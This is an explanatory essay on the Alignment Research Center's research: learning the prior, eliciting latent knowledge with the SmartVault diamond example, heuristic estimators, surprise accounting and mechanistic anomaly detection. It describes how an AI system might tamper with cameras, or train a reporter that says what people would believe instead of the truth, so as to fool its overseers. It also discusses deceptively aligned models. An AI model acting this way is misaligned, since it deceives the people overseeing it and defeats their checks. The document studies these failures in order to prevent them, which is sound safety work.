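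Suppose that D is a large set of past forecasting questions with known outcomes, and that planners need answers to new questions about the coming years. Ordinary training fits a network to D and hopes that it will also work on the new questions. Whether it does depends on quirks of the training method, which have little to do with what a sensible person would learn from D. Under Christiano's proposal, a text Z sets out assumptions, models and estimates. A person judges how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z), and how likely each outcome *y* of a question *x* would be if Z were true. A network *f* learns to imitate this last judgement, and a search then looks for the Z that maximises

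log Prior(Z) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, Z)

where the sum covers every question in D. Suppose a person finds one text a hundred times less plausible than another. That costs it log 100, or about 4.6. But if it raises the probability of the true outcome from 50% to 60% on each of 100 questions, it gains 100 × log 1.2, or about 18.2, and wins easily.

A person can use the winning text, Z, to answer a sample of the new questions, and a network can learn from those answers how to answer the rest. Extrapolating from past to future now depends on human judgement. If Z is too long for a person to read, amplification or debate could help people use it. Christiano thought the method might resolve the problem of inaccessible information, and said he was more optimistic than he had been a month before.

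He was more doubtful in his later comments on the post. He wrote that Z would probably have to look a lot like an ordinary network's weights to compete with that network, in which case the method might only restate the problem. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version under the name ARC later used, and calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

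In a 2021 post on his research method, Christiano described a case in which the simplest version fails. Suppose the best predictive model describes the world as atoms, and the camera's data is easy to read off the simulated atoms. Z then needs to describe only the atoms and the reading procedure. Adding a sentence identifying which atoms make up a person would lower Prior(Z), because each further claim makes a text less probable, and it would not improve any prediction. The search would therefore leave it out. Someone using Z could then predict every pixel of a video without knowing whether anyone in it was alive.

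Christiano then found a flaw in his own story, which is that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But the same difficulty arises even if a model doesn't simulate atoms, as long as it uses concepts that are more basic than human ones or simply alien to them. He estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that survived every plausible story of this kind.

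### The diamond in the vault

ARC gave the problem a standard form in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. No person knows how to operate all the devices well, so an AI system operates them.

The main part of this system is a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and rate them, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating. People don't have to understand the actions, which may be far too complicated for them.

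Some of those actions may keep the diamond safe, but others may swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, producing video that looks just as good. More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any number of sensors, and the researchers thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

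ARC proposed extracting information about tampering from the predictor itself. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robber has tampered with it, its calculations must account for the tampering. Trainers add a second output, called the reporter, to the network. The reporter has access to everything the predictor computes to produce its video, and it answers questions in English, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers honestly, people can reject the bad plans without understanding how the tampering works. In this setting, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the reporter to answer honestly.

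ARC had no formal definition of what a model "knows" and worked with clear cases. In these, the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a question about something concrete that people understand, even though some feature of its computation tracks the truth and improves its predictions by doing so. Derek Shiller objected that it is hard to tell a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. This is a real difficulty for any general solution, because a model that predicts people must represent many things it does not rely on, including people's mistakes. It matters less for the failures that follow, in which the predictor must use the fact that a theft occurred to predict the video correctly.

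### Two reporters with the same score

To show how training could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of possible facts, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. If you know the values of some nodes, you can use the net to calculate probabilities for the rest. The person's net might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a separate node for what occupies each point in space.

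ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, works out whether it is in the vault or a robber's pack, and answers accordingly. ARC fears that the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The human simulator is BAD in a setting where its difference from the direct translator is easier to see.

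| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber openly carries it off | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect false image | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Trainers can supply reliable answers only for situations like those in the first two rows. If people label only situations they understand, and make no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator both give the correct label. The loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce, depends only on how far the answers differ from the labels, so both reporters have the same loss however many labels there are. If people get ten labels wrong out of 10,000, the human simulator reproduces all ten errors, while the direct translator's correct answers increase its loss.

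Training might still produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. The ELK report considers this plausible because the predictor already understands the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account, likens the outcome to a coin flip, but nobody knows the odds. The labels give no reason to expect honesty in the third row, the only one where people need the reporter's help. If training does produce the human simulator, the search for good plans will once again favour plans that fool people.

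### Builder and breaker

ARC develops ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as labelling easy questions and hoping that the reporter will also answer hard ones honestly. The breaker describes a situation in which the strategy might fail, such as one where the predictor and a person have different Bayes nets. The builder says what the reporter should do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. The breaker needs a new story if that argument succeeds, and the builder needs a new strategy if it fails.

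Both players can leave details vague as long as they could fill them in on request. If a proposal survives every attack, the game has ended well and the proposal is ready for experiments. The game is also useful if one story defeats every proposal anybody can think of and makes people doubt that a solution exists.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't reason with one tidy Bayes net. But they argue that a real network probably does something similar some of the time, and that a training strategy shouldn't fail just because the predictor is tidy. They also doubt that a messier predictor would be easier to translate.

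A win for the breaker shows that a strategy could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues think simple training may work in practice, as optimists expect, but they want a method that doesn't depend on the optimists being right.

### Getting better labels

If ordinary labels cannot separate the two reporters, perhaps labels from better-informed people can. One suggestion is to let a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

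The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and matches every label. But a superhuman system might exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. The thorough observer would miss that attack, so the reporter would miss it too.

The next suggestion is to teach people more, using AI assistants trained by amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants work perfectly and honestly explain whatever they discover. They still find that teaching people everything the predictor knows could take too much computation. The predictor learned through gradient descent, whereas people and their assistants learn through hypotheses and experiments that they understand. Explaining why a protein folds a certain way may take far more computation than predicting how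 it folds. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the unsafe system, because developers would be tempted to skip one that needs far more. If people can't learn everything the predictor knows within that limit, the breaker's reporter imitates the best-informed person the limit allows, and fails when an attack depends on something that person doesn't know.

The method from *Learning the prior* would let people adopt the best Bayes net that gradient descent can find, but this net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopt it could then predict the video perfectly and still not know how to answer the question about the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching such a net to human concepts ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a description of the world treats as real. ARC named this mapping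 between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty when it announced the report.

The researchers saw some hope even in this case. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their program and a computer to run it on. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but with the program running in front of us, we might find the part that corresponds to a familiar room in only a few years. The right match might be obvious once we found it. To use this in training, however, someone has to specify how people would recognise the right match for any predictor. Until then, training a reporter on human judgements can still produce one that merely agrees with what people believe.

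### Penalising the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues therefore turned from the reporters' answers to how the reporters compute them. They thought they would probably need information beyond behaviour, because many reporters would answer correctly in training and some of those would later mislead people. The reporter already takes the predictor's internal state as input, and the proposals in this part of the report also measure the reporter's own parameters and computation. ELK therefore used more than inputs and outputs from the start. It still fits the original premise if that premise means that no person has to understand the trained model, because a trained program interprets the model's internal state.

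The simplest strategy is to penalise complicated reporters during training. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, whereas a direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones, so the penalty might favour the translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The model of human thinking stays the same size, but the translator may have to grow. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fundamental fields, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects before it reaches people. At some size of predictor, the translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator.

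Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to reason through the human model, while the translator can look up work that the predictor has already done. Looking things up also becomes slow if the predictor has, say, 10¹³ nodes. But the translator's speed advantage may grow with the predictor, as long as the simulated human has to solve harder problems to keep up.

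The breaker therefore supposes that the training questions are not very hard. If a simulated human can answer them with a fixed amount of work, translation is slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Trainers could add harder questions, but these help only if the predictor can answer them. If neither a person nor the predictor can decode an encrypted message, for instance, the translator has no answer to look up. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones, because they could not rule out a set of questions hard enough for the simulator and easy enough for the translator.

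Another proposal penalises a reporter for depending on what people will see. The predictor has to work out what happens in the room before it can work out the video, so a reporter that relies on the finished video is suspect. Suppose a robber puts a false screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator also needs the predictor to work out the rip, because a person watching the video would notice nothing wrong until then. If training penalises each reporter for its own computation and for all the predictor's computation that it relies on, the translator should receive the smaller penalty.

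In the breaker's reply, the robber first tampers with the camera, so well that nobody will ever detect it, and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it. The reporter then says that the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether the robber takes it.

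The last of these proposals compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Two situations might have almost the same actions and video, with tampering that people can see in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one reveals that its answers depend on what people can see. The breaker's new reporter gives whatever set of answers will pass a person's consistency checks, instead of imitating the person's view of each situation separately. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a set always exists, and that finding it might take less work than translating a very large predictor, though they considered their argument far from conclusive.

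### What a solution would have provided

A reporter that passed all these tests would answer only plain questions, such as whether a person was alive or whether somebody had replaced them with an actor. It could not answer whether a distant future was good. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough. Someone could use the answers to choose a near-future version of themselves whose judgement they trusted, and that version could choose another from slightly further ahead. Later versions would have had time to grow wiser, and they would judge the questions that nobody can judge today.

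This plan leaves room for manipulation that nobody would notice. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips. A plain question would not reveal anything wrong at any point. The report suggests considering all the other advertisements the person might equally well have seen. If almost every other version of them would dislike the paperclips, the AI should discount the one who wants them. The report offers this only as a best guess, and making it precise would involve many complications.

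ARC needed the reporter to distinguish the normal reason a scene looks normal from every other reason. For example, a chair may look the same as it did a minute ago because nobody has touched it, or because somebody has replaced it with a careful copy. ARC later based its anomaly-detection answer to the vault example on the same distinction.

They also acknowledged that the plan could produce a deceptively aligned model. They hoped a solution to ELK would help with this problem too, because both require a way to prefer an honest model over a dishonest one that gets the same score.

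The researchers at first thought the hardest part would be finding any training score that favoured the direct translator. By the end of the report, several of their penalties favoured it in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC held a prize contest that, according to Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. In January 2025, the topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still described ELK as an open problem.

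## The third approach: formal explanations of what a network does

After the ELK report, ARC needed a program that could tell whether a scene looked normal for the usual reason or for a different one. The camera in the vault, for example, may show a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody has hung a picture in front of the lens. Nobody could write that program yet, because nobody had a definition of "reason" that a computer could apply to a network's weights.

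In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a way to look for formal explanations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is mostly about prime numbers, pool balls and logic circuits, and discusses machine learning only in a short appendix. But when ARC announced the paper, it called the subject "an open problem currently central to our approach" to ELK.

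### Guessing by multiplication

A mathematician who knows the probabilities of A and B, but nothing about how they relate, can estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B). This rule is called the presumption of independence. It also estimates the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The rule is old, and the mathematician Terence Tao stated it in nearly the same form in 2012. ARC wanted to make it exact enough for a computer to use, including knowing when to drop it, which people still do by judgement.

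Suppose we toss two fair coins, *a* and *b*. Let A be the event that both land heads, and B the event that at least one does. The probability of A is the product 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. B fails only if both coins land tails, so its probability is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Both figures are right because the coins are independent.

Suppose somebody wants the probability that A and B both happen, and knows only that their probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. Presuming independence gives 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Then a friend points out that two heads always include at least one head, so A never happens without B. The probability of both is therefore the probability of A, and the estimate rises from 3/16 to 1/4.

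A program can easily estimate the probability that a logic circuit outputs 1. The circuit is a series of gates, each of which combines two earlier values by a rule such as "and" or "or". The program gives each input a probability of 1/2, then goes through the gates in order, multiplying probabilities as if the two values entering each gate were independent. For one circuit with three inputs, Christiano and colleagues get 30/64, or about 0.47, but the true probability is 0.25. The estimate is too high because the last gate outputs 1 only when the two gates before it disagree, and they usually agree since they share an input.

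ARC wanted a program that could also make the friend's correction. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a formal expression for a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess of Y given those arguments. ARC later wrote this guess as G(Y | Π). In the coin example, G returns 3/16 with no arguments and 1/4 once Π contains the argument that A implies B. For a neural network, Y might be its average error on some task, and the arguments would be about its weights. A heuristic explanation is an argument of this kind, which shows why a computation behaves as it does but can still be revised.

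The estimator is given arguments and doesn't have to find them, just as a proof checker is given proofs. A single proof settles a question, but these arguments can conflict, so the estimator must be able to combine them. If Alice has a reason to think a claim is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to return one number that reflects both.

### Twin primes and cubes

Twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many pairs, but nobody has proved it. A short heuristic argument supports this belief. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same is true of the number two above it. If the two events are independent, both numbers are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows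 without limit as N increases. If different pairs are also independent of each other, then there are infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

The two events are not quite independent, so the estimate needs correcting. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but *x* and *x* + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. The probability that neither number is divisible by 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but only 1/3 for *x* and *x* + 2, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. Each larger prime reduces it by a smaller fraction. Together these corrections leave the estimate about 30% above N/(ln N)².

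The same method fails badly for primes one apart. If we overlook that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, it again predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs, and infinitely many in total. But the only such pair is 2 and 3. A heuristic probability of 1 therefore doesn't mean certainty, because it accounts for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed yet.

Fermat's last theorem provides a harder test. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. For fourth powers, Christiano and colleagues first estimate a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking a small case by hand lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Every solution has multiples, which are not separate coincidences, and accounting for this lowers it to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2%. After a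 modest number of further checks, they are 99.99% confident that there is no solution.

No two positive cubes add up to a cube, although the first estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability falls from nearly 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues call this revision very distinctive, and the simple estimate usually holds up. For example, Euler conjectured in 1769 that no three fourth powers add up to a fourth power. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread, and in 1988 a mathematician found one.

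They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory to judge how often such arguments are available, and estimated that they could find a convincing one for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard a researcher can be too easily convinced.

### How this differs from proof and from sampling

A proof checker marks a claim as proved, disproved or unsettled, and once it accepts a proof, no later argument changes the result. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even before it has any arguments, and a further argument may change that number. Heuristic arguments are therefore much easier to find than proofs, because they only have to account for the connections somebody has noticed, while a proof has to rule out all the others.

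A pool table shows how much simpler an estimate can be than an exact answer. Suppose that 15 balls start on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and we want the chance that most of them are on the left 20 seconds later. An exact answer has to track 60 numbers together, the position and velocity of every ball. Treating the balls as independent reduces the problem to four numbers, the position and velocity of a single ball, and gives an answer extremely close to 50%. But some systems of moving particles stay organised, and this kind of estimate would be completely wrong about one in which complex life evolves. Proving the estimate right for a large system would therefore in effect mean proving that life is rare in it.

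Sampling requires neither a proof nor the presumption of independence. Someone who tossed the two coins 1,000 times would see A and B happen together about 250 times, enough to show that 3/16 is wrong, but would not learn that A implies B. Christiano and colleagues grant that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is more convincing than any heuristic argument that it nearly always will, but they object that sampling doesn't explain why. A program is just as easy to sample after someone scrambles its code to make it unreadable, but proving anything about its outputs would require unscrambling it.

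Suppose someone computes a thousand randomly chosen terms of an enormous sum and finds that each equals 7. A sampling method would treat the other terms as probably 7 too, and multiply 7 by the number of terms. The kind of estimator ARC wants would replace its estimates for those thousand terms with 7 and leave the rest unchanged, because it has no explanation for why the others would be the same. ARC calls this deductive reasoning. It derives a computation's behaviour from the computation's definition, and never infers an unknown cause from observed behaviour.

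Deduction gives up a lot of useful evidence, but it can be much faster than sampling when the event is rare. Sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², while for many circuits deduction can distinguish them by multiplying a few hundred numbers. ARC's later work on low probability estimation builds on this advantage.

ARC could not define the boundary between the two kinds of reasoning. A sampling program satisfies the formal definition of a heuristic estimator, and banning randomness would not exclude it, since a program can choose its test inputs by a fixed rule that only looks random. Christiano and colleagues relied on the intuition that proofs explain things because they expose structure, and that an argument can expose structure without giving certainty. The claim that a heuristic argument shows *why* something is true depends on this intuition,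 which they say they cannot make precise.

### What ARC asked of an estimator

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. They stated the last two only informally.

- It returns the right value for a constant: G(*c* | Π) = *c*.
- It is linear: G(*a*X + *b*Y | Π) = *a*G(X | Π) + *b*G(Y | Π).
- It respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
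- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- If nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

These properties are less trivial than they look. For example, one possible estimator returns the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, but too complicated for anyone to prove more about them, this estimator gives each of their four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, although exactly one combination must be true, so the estimator isn't linear.

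ARC did not require every argument to improve the estimate, because even an ideal reasoner would fail that requirement. Suppose three quantities are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Anyone who chooses which arguments to submit can exploit this, for example by calculating only the positive terms in a long sum.

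In 2022 ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties. Its best attempt, cumulant propagation, often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. Eric Neyman, one of the paper's three authors, later studied an algorithm for logic circuits that is linear and respects proofs. It writes down every constraint that these two properties impose on its estimates and solves them together. But it fails on irrelevance, because an argument that contains no useful information can change its estimates. Linearity and respect for proofs are therefore not enough to make an estimator good.

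### Errors that nobody can predict

In 2024 ARC looked for a further property to narrow the field. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory. If a forecaster knows that tomorrow she will think rain 70% likely, she already has the information she needs to think so today. The law of iterated expectations makes this exact: the expected value of a later, better-informed expectation equals the present one. For estimators, the corresponding rule is

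G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are among those in Π. ARC calls this iterated estimation.

In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a root, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty, the estimate reaches the true answer, 78. Iterated estimation requires an estimator that has only the first digit to answer 90.5 when asked what its estimate will be after the second, because it has no reason to expect a move in either direction.

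A stronger version, error orthogonality, also requires that the estimator's estimate of another quantity X must not predict its error in Y. If it did, adding a multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would make the estimate of Y more accurate, and the estimator should already include that correction.

Both rules are hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially, with a special instruction that recognises questions about its own future estimates and returns the required number. Both rules also concern the estimator's estimates about its own code, so they give little help in working out what it should return for a simple sum.

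Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete version, which they called accuracy. It requires the errors to average zero over a chosen collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They tested it on the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for large grids, but there are three quick estimates, which use only the row totals, only the column totals, or only the total of the whole grid.

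A grid with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row has a permanent of 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The row estimate is half the product of the row totals, ½ × 3 × 7 = 10.5. The column estimate is ½ × 4 × 6 = 12, and the whole-grid estimate is 10² ÷ 8 = 12.5. Each rests on a different presumption of independence, so an estimator that has all three needs a way to merge them. A natural way is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-grid estimate, which gives 10.08.

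This merge is not accurate in ARC's sense. The standard statistical merge, a weighted sum fitted by linear regression, is accurate over random grids, but it can return a negative permanent for a grid with no negative numbers. For example, in a three-by-three grid of zeros with a single 1, the row and column estimates are zero and the whole-grid estimate is positive, but the regression subtracts a multiple of the whole-grid estimate, so the result is negative. Any proof that the permanent cannot be negative should have ruled that answer out. Christiano and colleagues knew of no natural method that was accurate and also never gave a negative estimate for a quantity that cannot be negative. For another simple problem, they proved that finding an exactly accurate weighted sum of estimates is as hard as counting problems that computer scientists think no fast algorithm can solve. The choice of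 problems to average over also seemed arbitrary.

They rejected accuracy but had no satisfactory replacement. They still thought it plausible that some further property, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would single out reasonable estimators. After two papers, ARC had a clearer list of requirements and had learned from several failures, but it still had no estimator that met those requirements.

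### Scoring an explanation by its surprise

An estimator says what follows from an argument. ARC also needed to say which arguments are good ones. Checking every possible input to a circuit is a valid way to show that it always outputs 1, but it explains almost nothing, because the reader is left wondering why every check came out the same way. The 2022 paper suggested that a good explanation should make the fact unsurprising without containing as many surprises itself. Jacob Hilton developed this into a method called surprise accounting in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024. Its formula is

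total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

and a lower total is better. Both parts are in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and ten heads in a row carry ten.

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, built from "and", "or" and "not" gates that look randomly chosen. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits of surprise.

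| What the explanation has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the "not" gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each "and" in one half faces an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An "or" gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an "or" takes one bit and saves nearly 150. The pattern of "not" gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE only from 75% to about 78%. Noticing this pattern takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more. Also noticing how the "and" and "or" gates match up takes another 7 bits and shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. The circuit therefore computes "something or its opposite", which is always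 true.

This last explanation is a proof and the earlier ones are not, but the score measures them all on the same scale. Hilton could also tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. He had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so there was no more structure to find unless some had arisen by chance. In general, he suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

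Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a long table of a network's memorised facts counts as an explanation of its behaviour. According to Hilton, it does under this method, unless somebody finds an explanation with a lower total, such as one that uses a general rule the network has learned.

Surprise accounting depends on starting assumptions that the formula doesn't specify. Noticing the "or" gate adds one bit to the total only if "and" and "or" were equally likely to begin with. Someone who expected mostly "or" gates would add less, and would also have found the circuit's behaviour less surprising. The choice of assumptions hardly matters for a small circuit, but there is no obvious starting assumption for the weights of a trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many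 missing details. Surprise accounting also doesn't stop selective arguments from misleading an estimator, though it should help a search find short arguments that reveal structure rather than long partial calculations.

### Between verification and interpretability

ARC hopes to combine the advantages of formal verification with those of mechanistic interpretability.

To see how far proof could go, ARC supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others on a small transformer trained to pick out the largest of several numbers. They proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof ran the network on every input and gave the best possible bound. The shortest used only the fact that accuracy cannot be below 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure could be shorter for the same bound, which supports the idea that a short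 proof contains understanding. But the best provable bounds became looser as the proofs became shorter.

The Alignment Research Center blames the strictness of proof. A proof has to account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the task, and allow for the worst case of each. These allowances add up. Often the parts don't interact in any special way, but this is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise. With a heuristic explanation, researchers can assume there is no structure until someone points some out.

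Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same small transformer. It roughly followed one of the proofs but estimated the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and its figures came much closer to the network's true accuracy. This is encouraging, but unlike the proofs, Wu's explanation doesn't guarantee its figures. Anyone can also measure the accuracy of such a small network directly. The result shows that the presumption of independence works on a trained network people already understand well, but not whether it works on poorly understood ones.

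People outside ARC also have doubts about proof. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he said that many papers he had seen "substantially over-claim".

Interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. In one well-known analysis of an image network, they found two units that respond to curves, one feeding into the other, and concluded that the earlier unit helps activate the later one. A third unit might cancel this effect, but they presumed that no such unit existed because nobody had found one. ARC wants to formalize this kind of presumption so that a computer can make it millions of times.

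The case for formal explanations begins with the limits of testing, which can miss failures that are rare, that appear only in new circumstances, or that occur in answers nobody can check. Catching these failures therefore requires looking inside the network, and there are two established ways to do that. Interpretability needs an explanation that people can understand, and verification needs a proof short enough to find, but such explanations and proofs may not exist. Current interpretability methods also assume that networks store concepts in a particular, fairly simple way.

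The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a plainer account of the 2024 paper, argues that heuristic explanations require neither human understanding nor proof. A heuristic explanation is a formal object, like a proof, so a computer can use it even if it is too long or strange for a person to follow. Like an interpretability finding, it doesn't have to be certain, so a short one may exist where no short proof does. If a large network does something for reasons that fit no human concept and that nobody can prove, a heuristic explanation could still describe those reasons, while a proof or an interpretability finding could not.

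This is a strong reason to want an estimator, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A heuristic estimate is also only as good as the search for arguments behind it, so people would have to trust that search. The case of the cubes shows that one missing argument can reverse an estimate, whereas readers can rely on a valid proof even if the search for it was careless. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will make the conclusion robust without anyone having to rule out every possible structure.

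Software would do the search. In Hilton's outline, researchers start with a general-purpose explanation that has many adjustable settings. In the circuit, these would record whether each pair of gates is the same or different. In a real network, they might belong to an activation model, which gives a probability for every pattern of the numbers the network computes along the way. Gradient descent then adjusts the settings to reduce the total surprise. ARC expects this would have to run alongside the network's own training, so that the explanation can take account of how training produced each feature, including any hidden features somebody planted. Explaining everything a large model does would probably still be too hard, so ARC wants the score to reward detail only where it bears on potentially catastrophic behaviour.

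## How explanations are meant to catch misaligned behaviour

A heuristic explanation of a network is a formal but revisable account of why its weights make it behave as it does. Even if researchers find one, they may not be able to read it, so its value depends on what a program can do with it. Between 2022 and 2024, ARC described three uses. A program could flag outputs that the usual explanation doesn't cover, estimate the chance of a failure too rare to observe, or use the internal workings of a fast, untrusted model to predict what a slow, trusted one would output. All three are still plans because they require a good heuristic estimator, which nobody has built.

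### The usual reason for a diamond

ARC calls its approach mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). ARC's Mark Xu explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan by analogy with quality control. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still measure its widgets and throw out any that are far from the average. ARC wants to check a model's reasoning for anomalies in the same way, because if a model misbehaves cleverly enough, its outputs may look normal on every measurement.

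Christiano applied the idea to the vault in November 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The model predicts what the cameras will show. When it predicts that they will show a diamond, the diamond may really be in the vault, or the image may be the result of tampering. The procedure has four steps.

1. People collect situations in which the cameras show a diamond and they are confident that nobody has tampered with anything.
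2. A program searches for an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in these situations.
3. The model predicts a diamond for a new plan.
4. The program checks whether the explanation also accounts for the new prediction. If it doesn't, people reject the plan.

There is a lot to explain in the second step, because a picture of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels that has to agree across several cameras and stay the same from one moment to the next. It should be possible to explain this pattern from the model's weights and inputs alone, without mentioning that training rewarded the model for matching reality, because the finished weights produce the predictions without any further training. In a simple model, the explanation might be that the model represents objects and predicts that they will persist. In a model that simulates physics, it might be that light reflects off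 a stable arrangement of atoms.

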